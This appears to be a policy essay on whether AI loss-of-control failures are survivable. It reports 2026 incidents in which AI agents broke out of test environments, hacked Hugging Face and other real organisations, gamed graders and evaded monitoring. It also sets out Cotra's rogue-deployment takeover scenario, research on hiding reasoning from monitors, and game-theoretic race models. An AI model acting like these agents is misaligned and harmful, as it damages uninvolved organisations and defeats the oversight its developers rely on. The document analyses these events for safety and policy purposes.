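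The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. This was a mild version of the earlier worry that no trustworthy AI would be available to help with a recovery. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another company's model.

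### The cases at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing an exercise much like ExploitGym. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet.

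State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) dates the earliest of these break-ins to April. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* lists access to a company's live data, harmful software that a model put on the public internet, and a compromised company network. Neither Anthropic nor the victims detected the activity at the time. Anthropic says it began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed anything.

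The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same week. It had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took such action in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

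The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when staff noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's systems. Cyber Daily reports that they began investigating within an hour, then ended the tests and quarantined the test environments. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that the agents' attempts all failed and, as far as it knows, harmed nobody. The institute was still worried by signs of new and possibly deceptive behaviour that was more severe than it had expected, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

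Whether this was a loss of control is debatable. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what not to do on the internet, so the limits they overstepped were partly unstated. The 8 percent figure is also weak evidence of how AI agents behave in ordinary use, because it comes from a single test with weakened safeguards.

There were probably other incidents. In May, OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, but nobody disclosed the attack until September, when Willison (2026) drew attention to it.

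### Whether control or luck limited the harm

The table treats the events at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI separately, because different people stopped them.

| Case | Severity | Time to detection | Who detected it | Harm | Means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | High: administrator access to live systems | About two days | Hugging Face | Stolen credentials and private code; five customer datasets opened | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons; Hugging Face shut out the rest and rebuilt its machines |
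| OpenAI's own network | High: administrator access to research machines | Up to ten days in July, after missed signs since May | OpenAI | Compromised research systems; no known effect on customers | OpenAI ended the tests, rebuilt its systems and locked away the models |
| Anthropic | Medium: break-ins at three organisations | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic, in old records | Access to live data; harmful software put online | None at the time; Anthropic later stopped its tests and told the victims |
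| AISI | Low: failed attempts | Up to three days | AISI | None known | AISI ended the tests and quarantined the environments |

At Hugging Face, both control and luck limited the harm. The company's monitoring worked and its staff acted quickly, but by then most of the attackers had disappeared for unexplained reasons. It also helped that the agents simulated destructive commands instead of running them, but a future victim can't count on that. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, this case has some features of Level 4, such as concealment and measurable harm.

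Inside OpenAI, people eventually took control, but the agents' mistakes helped them a lot. The agents crashed the service they had taken over, which led staff to discover the first intrusion, and they set off another alert on July 19. Agents that drew less attention might have continued for longer. Better detection alone would not have been enough, because an alert had also gone off at OpenAI on June 27. Somebody also had to understand the alert and be willing to stop the test.

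Anthropic's incident was recoverable almost entirely because of luck. Nobody knew about the intrusions in time to stop them, and they presumably ended when the test runs did. The models did limited damage because their exercise didn't require more.

In the UK case, the agents' attempts had already failed by the time the institute noticed them, either because the targets had good defences or because the agents weren't skilful enough. The institute's prompt and orderly response limited what might have happened next.

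In all these cases, the operators' main difficulty was finding out what was happening. Once they knew, they could end the tests, cancel credentials and shut the models down. No agent is known to have copied itself somewhere its operators couldn't reach, or to have had a way to retaliate for being switched off. The incidents therefore provide much evidence about how quickly people notice a loss of control, but very little about whether they could regain control from a system that resisted.

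The recoveries also depended on cooperation. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified their shared problem within a day because one was willing to ask and the other to answer. Schneier imagines the same attack coming from a Chinese company's model and writes that it "would be an international crisis". Even with the same technical damage, the victim might have thought the attack was deliberate, and the two sides would have had less reason to share what they knew.

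The record is weak evidence about the terminal share, *q*. If the OpenAI case, Anthropic's three break-ins and the UK case count as five independent loss-of-control failures, then by the method in the previous section, surviving all five rules out only values of *q* above 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The better reason to think *q* was low in these cases is that the agents were pursuing test scores and depended on computers their operators could turn off.

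### How close the Hugging Face incident came to something worse

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her starting point is the cheating that researchers had publicly documented six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or looked up answers they weren't supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted any one of them. She considers in particular the number of agents, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and lasting their unwanted goals are, and how much they deceive.

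Cotra argues that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that keep running secretly on an AI company's computers. She expects the most advanced agents to be capable of this within six months. The hidden agents could then weaken the systems meant to catch them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden agents could gain control of the company, and eventually of the governments and armies that relied on its products.

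Her six-month timetable covers only the first step, the rogue deployment. The later steps toward a takeover would take longer, and people would have chances to interrupt each of them. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months, and one objected that most of the usual routes, such as a robot uprising or a new biological weapon, would not be available by then. Another reader doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since communicating and hiding information can simply be useful ways to complete a task. That may well be true of the July agents, but it is only partly reassuring, because a system could also seize a company's computers to complete a task.

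"More than 50%" is an impression rather than a measurement, and Cotra's four criteria concern the agents' actions and goals more than how hard they would have been to stop. The agents were still far from hard to stop. They made little effort to hide from people, they lost access to Hugging Face when it cancelled their credentials, and OpenAI could lock the main model away. Cotra replies that they weren't trying, and thinks they could easily have been much sneakier if they had been concerned with human investigators instead of an automated grader.

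The strongest evidence for Cotra's view comes from July 19, outside the period she investigated. Some of the agents that took over OpenAI's machines that day ran on a different model. They had found keys and code that the earlier agents left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra describes them as building on the earlier agents' work. So shutting down one group of agents doesn't necessarily end the danger if another model can continue where they stopped. Nothing suggests that the first group planned this, whereas the agents in Cotra's scenario would do it on purpose.

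In the same interview she says that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get", because later agents may hide their tracks better and companies may play down what they find.

OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot", but it puts more weight on the unusual conditions. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. The test ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT made models less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym, by a factor of more than 100 in the best case. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

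This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from the version of ChatGPT that customers use. The cases at Anthropic and AISI fit the explanation too, since both organisations had turned off safeguards. But AI companies usually have their most capable models before anyone else can use them, and Cotra's scenario starts inside a company, so a safeguard that protects only customers would not interrupt it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also on sale to the public. Its agents played a smaller part, but they reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private data.

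OpenAI's figures have two further weaknesses. First, the company improved its monitoring in hindsight, specifically to catch behaviour like that seen in July, so the monitoring may work less well against a different kind of failure. Second, it tested the monitoring on agents that stated their plans openly. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", then considered it anyway. A monitor that reads such reasoning can catch agents like these fairly easily, but it might miss agents that had learned to keep their plans out of their reasoning.

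## Do survived failures make the next one less dangerous?

Surviving a failure makes the next one less dangerous only if someone finds and removes the cause before more capable systems bring new problems. This sometimes happens, as OpenAI and AISI both made real repairs after the incidents of summer 2026. But developers can fix the immediate fault without fixing its cause, and people often relax after a lucky escape. The newest AI systems are also harder to monitor than earlier ones.

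### What it takes to learn from a failure

The hopeful view is that AI developers could learn from failures as aviation does. After a crash, investigators work out the cause, the manufacturer changes the part or the procedure, and every airline hears about it. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares credit this kind of investigation with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. They also describe the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later Apollo missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded.

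For AI to improve in the same way, someone must first notice the failure and recognise that AI caused it. If a system that ran hospital equipment killed patients, each hospital might initially blame a power cut or a bad software update. Finding the cause requires trustworthy records and enough understanding of the system to interpret them. Removing that cause requires a method that changes the system's behaviour in general, and an organisation willing to accept the delay. For the lesson to spread, the organisation must also tell others, including its rivals, enough for them to act on. If each of these four steps independently has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 41 percent.

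AISI seems to have managed all of them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents acted against real people. It promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they ran and rethink their design. By the start of October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, and it published an account to help others do the same. AISI's problem was relatively easy, though, because it could restrict the internet access that had made the incident possible. A company that sells agents to work on the internet is less free to do that.

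Lessons from the Hugging Face attack spread unevenly. OpenAI's disclosure quickly led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three break-ins. But Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that other companies were still asking for details they needed three days after the disclosure. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, about five weeks after it admitted its part. Nobody disclosed the May attack on RubyGems until September, so other companies couldn't learn from it before the summer's incidents.

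### Fixing the symptom and leaving the cause

In its first repair, in early July, OpenAI closed the holes its staff knew about but didn't change the model's tendency to look for more. The agents found another way onto the internet almost as soon as testing resumed.

In August, OpenAI explained more fully why the model behaved this way. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code and probed the limits of their tools. The training rewarded some of this cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in later tests. OpenAI also believes that training agents to cooperate on shared tasks led them to cooperate on tasks they were supposed to do alone.

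Several of the company's later changes address those causes. It is using more graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Other changes, such as stricter isolation of test machines, are meant to limit the damage if this training fails. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold in late August.

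Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI company can learn from failures as NASA did. Engineers understood every component of the Apollo spacecraft, whereas nobody can trace an AI system's misbehaviour to a faulty part. They point out that chatbots continued to flatter users months after highly publicised cases in which this contributed to psychosis and suicide. OpenAI's August analysis partly answers them by identifying training that probably encouraged the behaviour, but it doesn't identify what changed inside the model. The company therefore has to judge its repair by watching how later models behave, and a model that behaves well when people check can still misbehave in other situations.

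Anthropic has shown that training can fix more than the specific misbehaviour that prompted it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. When the researchers instead trained models directly on cases like those in the test, the models did better on the test but no better in separate audits. This is a problem for anyone responding to an incident, because the obvious response is to train the model on examples of the incident until the misbehaviour stops.

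Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, was less encouraging. In it, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because some training carries over to new situations and much of it doesn't. Developers don't yet seem able to tell reliably which kind they have done. OpenAI itself warns that future incidents may not resemble July's.

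### Why a lucky escape can make people less careful

Even a developer that could find and remove the cause of a failure might not try if the failure did little harm. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have studied how people react to near misses that ended well only by chance.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. The danger felt smaller to them, though they hadn't necessarily lowered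 their estimate of the probability of disaster. This suggests that repeating the odds would not have made them careful.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, similarly found that hearing about past near misses made people less likely to buy flood insurance. According to ASIS's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), about 100 people, including business students, imagined that they had just bought a house in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about past near misses, another heard of one the year before, and the rest heard of near misses in the past three seasons.

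Whether a near miss makes people more or less cautious can depend on how they see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared near misses that people saw as disasters that "did not occur" with ones they saw as disasters that "almost happened". The first view led people to underestimate the danger and take more risks, while the second encouraged precautions. The pattern held for household evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with varying real-life experience of the hazard.

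It's less clear that an alarming near miss makes people more careful than no near miss would. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who heard about none or about one with obvious bad consequences. The harmless version made people more optimistic but didn't change their general appetite for risk. So a frightening description may mostly cancel the false comfort a near miss gives. That would be useful, but much less so than people hope when they expect a warning shot to change everyone's mind.

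These experiments mostly asked people to imagine a danger, and people may act differently when they face a real one. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites Dow and Cutter's study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for the first, which struck North Carolina instead. Evacuating unnecessarily had only a minor effect on whether they evacuated for the second.

It is sometimes reasonable to feel safer after a near miss. If nobody knows how often a containment failure turns into a disaster, each harmless one is some evidence that it rarely does. But if one in fifty were already known to do so, another harmless failure would not be reassuring, and an increase in failures would be worrying. Going from two a year to ten would mean expecting a disaster every five years instead of every 25. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, so reasonable people can disagree about whether a run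 of harmless incidents is good news.

AISI describes a near miss in its own testing that fits both readings. It had accidentally made a cyber test impossible to solve. In trying to cheat, the model went as far as running code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This triggered a security alert, and no damage followed. The optimistic reading is that the alarm worked, and the pessimistic one is that a simple setup error was enough to make a model attack its testers.

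### How small failures become normal

A long series of lucky escapes can also change what an organisation considers normal. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers never intended hot gas to reach them. After several earlier flights, engineers found that gas had reached the rings and damaged them. Each time, they analysed the damage, decided that the rings still had enough margin of safety, and classified the risk as acceptable. The next shuttle came back safely, which seemed to prove them right, and they came to expect the damage.

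The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued for a delay because they feared that the cold would stop the rings from sealing properly. Their data were incomplete, and managers overruled them. Vaughan concluded that the managers had followed the safety rules, under which NASA had already accepted damage to the rings many times, rather than knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. She called this gradual acceptance the "normalization of deviance".

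Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same with AI: "When the AIs try a little harder to escape tomorrow, it won't be news." OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face attack somewhat resembles Vaughan's account. Staff let several early signs pass in May and June. But this happened over weeks rather than years, and poor communication between teams probably explains at least as much as growing tolerance does.

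### One person's warning is another's minor bug

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects more basically to relying on warning shots, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Some people saw an early form of dangerous behaviour, while others saw a minor bug that was easy to patch. The event couldn't settle the disagreement because nothing terrible had happened, and if it had, people would have called it a disaster instead of a warning. Weak systems also misbehave clumsily, so early attempts at manipulation may seem funny. On Gwern's account, people who promise to take the risk seriously after a warning shot haven't committed to acting on any particular event, because they will call an event a warning shot only if it convinces them.

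The public reaction to the Hugging Face attack partly supports this. OpenAI called the attack a warning shot, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. In an interview for Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company can seek publicity from a dangerous event, but suspicion of its motives makes the danger easier to dismiss.

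People who agree that an event is a warning may still draw opposite lessons from it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who tricks an AI system into helping make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the system was too stupid to notice the trick, and that the solution is to build smarter systems.

Gwern's objection is strong against the hope that an accident will persuade sceptics, but weaker against the hope that engineers will learn from one. AISI didn't need anyone else's agreement to restrict its agents' access to the internet. But the two hopes are connected, because someone who sees only a minor bug will probably fix only the bug.

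### Whether repairs keep up with capabilities

Even good repairs may not keep up with advances in AI. Suppose that between one loss-of-control failure and the next, those advances multiply the terminal share, *q*, by *g*, while repairs remove a fraction *r* of the risk. The new *q* is then *g*(1 − *r*) times the old one, so it falls only if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*g*. For example, if advances would double *q*, repairs must remove more than half of the risk to make the next failure less dangerous than the last.

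The earlier example started with a *q* of 0.1 percent that doubled after each failure, which gave a 72 percent chance of at least one terminal failure in ten. If repairs remove 30 percent of the risk each time, that chance drops to about 7 percent. The repairs are clearly worth making, but the tenth failure is still about twenty times as likely to be terminal as the first. A government that looked only at the quality of the repairs could miss this increase.

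Nobody can measure *g* or *r*, but there is some evidence that oversight is falling behind. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing its risks. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how it might become harder to audit and monitor AI models and to investigate incidents. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

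One of these properties is that models usually have to write out their reasoning to solve a hard problem. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

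The researchers also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in at most about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so an attack as long and elaborate as the one on Hugging Face would probably still be hard to hide.

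The trend is a particular problem for OpenAI's repairs, which now rely heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Since July, OpenAI has required these monitors whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. As models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, the monitors will have less to read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. A monitor that would have caught July's agents more than a day early could therefore miss their successors, even if OpenAI runs it as planned.

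## When does the prospect of a survivable failure make racing look rational?

Racing can look rational if terminal failures are rare, recovery takes few resources and both rivals would lose a lot by slowing down. In the worked example below, racing beats mutual restraint only if the terminal share, *q*, is under about 3 percent, and modest changes to the assumptions change that threshold a lot. In several published models, mutual restraint is better than mutual racing whatever *q* is, because the models include no loss from delay.

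This comparison leaves out the fear that a rival will deploy first, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts will persist even after a warning shot.

### An illustration with two equal rivals

The example uses made-up numbers and comes from no published model. Two equally capable countries race to build very powerful AI. The winner gets a prize worth *V*, and each country has an even chance of winning it. The chance that the race ends without a loss-of-control failure is *π*. If there is a failure, nobody gets the prize. A terminal failure costs each country *D*, and a recoverable one costs each *h*. Each country can therefore expect

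½*πV* − (1 − *π*)[*qD* + (1 − *q*)*h*]

The first part is the average winnings and the second is the average damage.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the chance of no failure is 80 percent, and the loss is 1,000 from a terminal failure or 20 from a recoverable one. Each country then wins 40 on average, before subtracting losses from failure. Under mutual restraint, each would get 30. This is less than the 50 each could expect from a race that never went wrong, because restraint delays the benefits of AI.

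If every failure is terminal, the average damage is 200 and racing is worth −160. Restraint is worth 30, so it is better by 190, as in the no-winner argument. If every failure is recoverable, the average damage is 4 and racing is worth 36, which is 6 more than restraint. If a share *q* of failures is terminal, racing is worth 36 − 196*q*, so restraint is better once *q* passes 3.1 percent.

A government gives up 6 if it holds back when every failure would have been recoverable, but loses 190 if it races when every failure is terminal. Even at a *q* of 10 percent, racing is worth about 16, so racing by mistake still loses more than twice as much as needless restraint.

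People are unlikely to learn from experience which side of the threshold the world is on, because showing that *q* is below 3 percent would take 99 failures, all of them survived.

### How much rests on the numbers

The table shows the value of *q* below which racing beats restraint, for different values of *D* and *π*. The prize, the loss from a recoverable failure and the value of restraint stay the same.

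| Chance of no failure (*π*) | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 | *D* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Never | Never | Never |
| 80% | 37.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 90% | Always | 13.3% | 1.3% |
| 95% | Always | 33.7% | 3.3% |

"Never" means restraint is better even if every failure is recoverable, and "always" means racing is better even if every failure is terminal.

The harm from a terminal failure is probably the hardest number to choose. Setting it at 1,000 makes a permanent loss of control ten times as bad as winning is good. A leader who thinks mainly about the next election might choose a smaller number. Someone who counts all the people who might have lived in later centuries would choose a much larger one, which would put the threshold close to zero.

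The chance of no failure matters even more. With *D* at 1,000, survivability affects the decision only if that chance is between about 71 and 98 percent. Restraint is always better below that range, and racing is always better above it. Those who think a race would almost certainly end in a loss of control, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, can therefore concede that many failures are recoverable and still reject racing. Anyone nearly sure that alignment will work can justify racing without assuming that any failures are recoverable.

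Racing also looks rational only if the losses from a recoverable failure are fairly small. If each country lost 50 instead of 20 in such a failure, racing would be worth 30, the same as restraint, even with no terminal failures. Shutting down power grids to stop an AI system, as in the most severe response Gruetzemacher describes, could easily cause greater losses than that. But the formula assumes that a recoverable failure destroys the prize. If the countries could clean up, resume the race and still win the prize, the threshold would rise from about 3 percent to about 8 percent.

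The rivals may also have unequal chances of winning. A country with a 70 percent chance would prefer racing to restraint at any *q* below about 11 percent, while its rival, with a 30 percent chance, would prefer restraint at any *q*. So even if both countries agreed on the danger, one could find a treaty attractive and the other could find it unattractive.

The example's biggest simplification is that it counts only one failure, while a real race might bring several. If a race that goes wrong brings ten failures in a row and people survive them all, losing 20 each time, racing has an average payoff of zero, well below that of restraint. Even if recovery involved no loss, racing would beat restraint only if each failure had less than about a 0.5 percent chance of being terminal, compared with 5 percent for a single failure. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial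 General Intelligence*, adds accumulating risks to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### Models in which speed only helps a country beat its rival

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

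In the model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, *μ*, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, each of *n* teams settles on a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

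With two teams, full enmity and *μ* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Two teams with half as much enmity would choose complete safety. If the two teams with full enmity know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to take risks.

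The model includes only one kind of disaster, which reduces every competitor's payoff to zero whether or not people survive it. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note that this could include damage from which society eventually recovers. They suggest that payoffs might fall to zero in such a case if the disaster led to a complete ban on the technology, so competitors would lose the prize permanently even though society recovered. To represent a failure that left the winner with most of its lead, the model would need a payoff above zero.

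*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most economically and militarily important work. The first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both also lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first.

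Suppose being first is worth *A* = 100, being second is worth *B* = 20, and a country that holds back against an accelerating rival has a probability *x* = 0.3 of winning. If both hold back, each can expect 60. A country that then accelerates alone has a 70 percent chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff to 76 before subtracting the harm from the danger. It therefore gains 16 before that harm, or (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in general. If the harm is less than 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each accelerates although both would be better off if neither did. If the harm is greater, neither has a reason to break mutual restraint. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that slows down alone still suffers from the danger its rival creates.

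Abraham and colleagues call *c* a "terminal risk cost", meaning that countries bear it when AGI arrives, whether or not people can recover. It covers misuse and conflict as well as loss of control. If *c* were only the average damage in the illustration above, it would be 4 + 196*q*, which exceeds 16 once *q* passes about 6 percent. When *q* is below that, believing that most failures are recoverable would turn a situation in which restraint can hold into one in which each side wants to cheat.

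A second version of their model has many rounds, with some profit from AI in each round before AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if steady development earns more in those rounds than accelerated development. Recoverable accidents could help by making acceleration less profitable. The report leaves one such case for future work, in which minor accidents cause a public backlash that stalls progress.

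In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a similar contest to ask when two states would agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, pausing is completely safe and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, where *C* can be far greater than 1. The model also includes the size of one state's lead, the advantage of winning, and uncertainty about the technology.

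When two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state would pause even if its rival raced. Between those figures, both pausing and racing are stable, so the outcome depends on trust. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the lower threshold drops from 1.6 to about 0.8.

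This model also has a single outcome that is "ruinous for all", but one could treat *C* as an average over terminal and recoverable failures. With the costs from the illustration, the threshold of 1.6 corresponds to a *q* of about 14 percent. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as costly. If people also came to believe that they would survive it, that belief would make a moratorium less plausible.

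The thresholds of 6 and 14 percent mark the point at which one country would be tempted to break a pause that both prefer, which is different from what the 3 percent in the illustration measures. In all three published models, both sides do better under mutual restraint than under mutual racing even if *q* is zero, because two rivals who slow down equally keep the same chance of winning and lose nothing by waiting, so *q* can affect whether restraint lasts but not whether it is desirable.

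Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar ranking without a formula. They begin with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept: 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Only the order of these numbers matters. They then lower mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. With these changes, a country whose rival holds back gains nothing by racing, since both choices are worth 3.

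More recoverable failures might restore the payoff of mutual racing to 2, but mutual restraint would still be better. Their argument doesn't depend on failures being terminal. They count an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, so a disaster from which humanity recovered could easily qualify. In the terms of the illustration, they think *h* could be enormous. Anyone who wants to justify racing in response to their argument has to show that failures would do fairly little harm, as well as being survivable.

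Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each state would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. They argue that racing risks loss of control, war between great powers, and damage to liberal democracy. Better recovery from AI failures would do little about the last two.

### Models in which speed is valuable in itself

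Faster AI development could bring new medicines and economic growth sooner, even to a country with no rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this benefit and reaches a conclusion more favourable to racing. Players compete over a series of rounds, earning a small reward in each and a large prize for finishing first. Safe players pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move at a higher speed, *s*, but risk a personal setback that wipes out everything they have gained. A player that is unsafe throughout suffers the setback with probability *p*.

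Every failure in the main version of this model is survivable, because a player can lose at most its own winnings and its rival carries on. In a short race, where the final prize matters much more than the rewards along the way, two unsafe players reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Racing is better for both if *s*(1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* < 1 − 1/*s*.

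Players don't necessarily choose what is best for everyone, however. Han and colleagues assume that they copy whoever is doing well. Safe play then spreads only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), a stricter condition, because an unsafe player that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, there are three zones:

- Below a risk of 33 percent, racing is both the better choice for the group and the one players make.
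- Between 33 and 78 percent, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but players race anyway.
- Above 78 percent, players choose safety without any rules.

In these models, the lowest zone most clearly supports the idea that survivable failures can justify racing. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), which studies rewards and punishments in such races, warns that harsh penalties could suppress useful speed when the risk is low. In a long race, where the final prize is far away, Han and colleagues find conditions in which players are too cautious and society would benefit from more risk-taking.

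They also report that the results hold if racers share the setbacks. But sharing a loss of winnings is very different from permanently losing control of the future. In the model, *q* is zero, and its advice becomes unsafe as soon as a small fraction of setbacks are terminal. With a 30 percent chance of a setback, if one setback in ten were terminal, racing in the lowest zone would carry a 3 percent risk of a permanent loss of control, which the formula leaves out.

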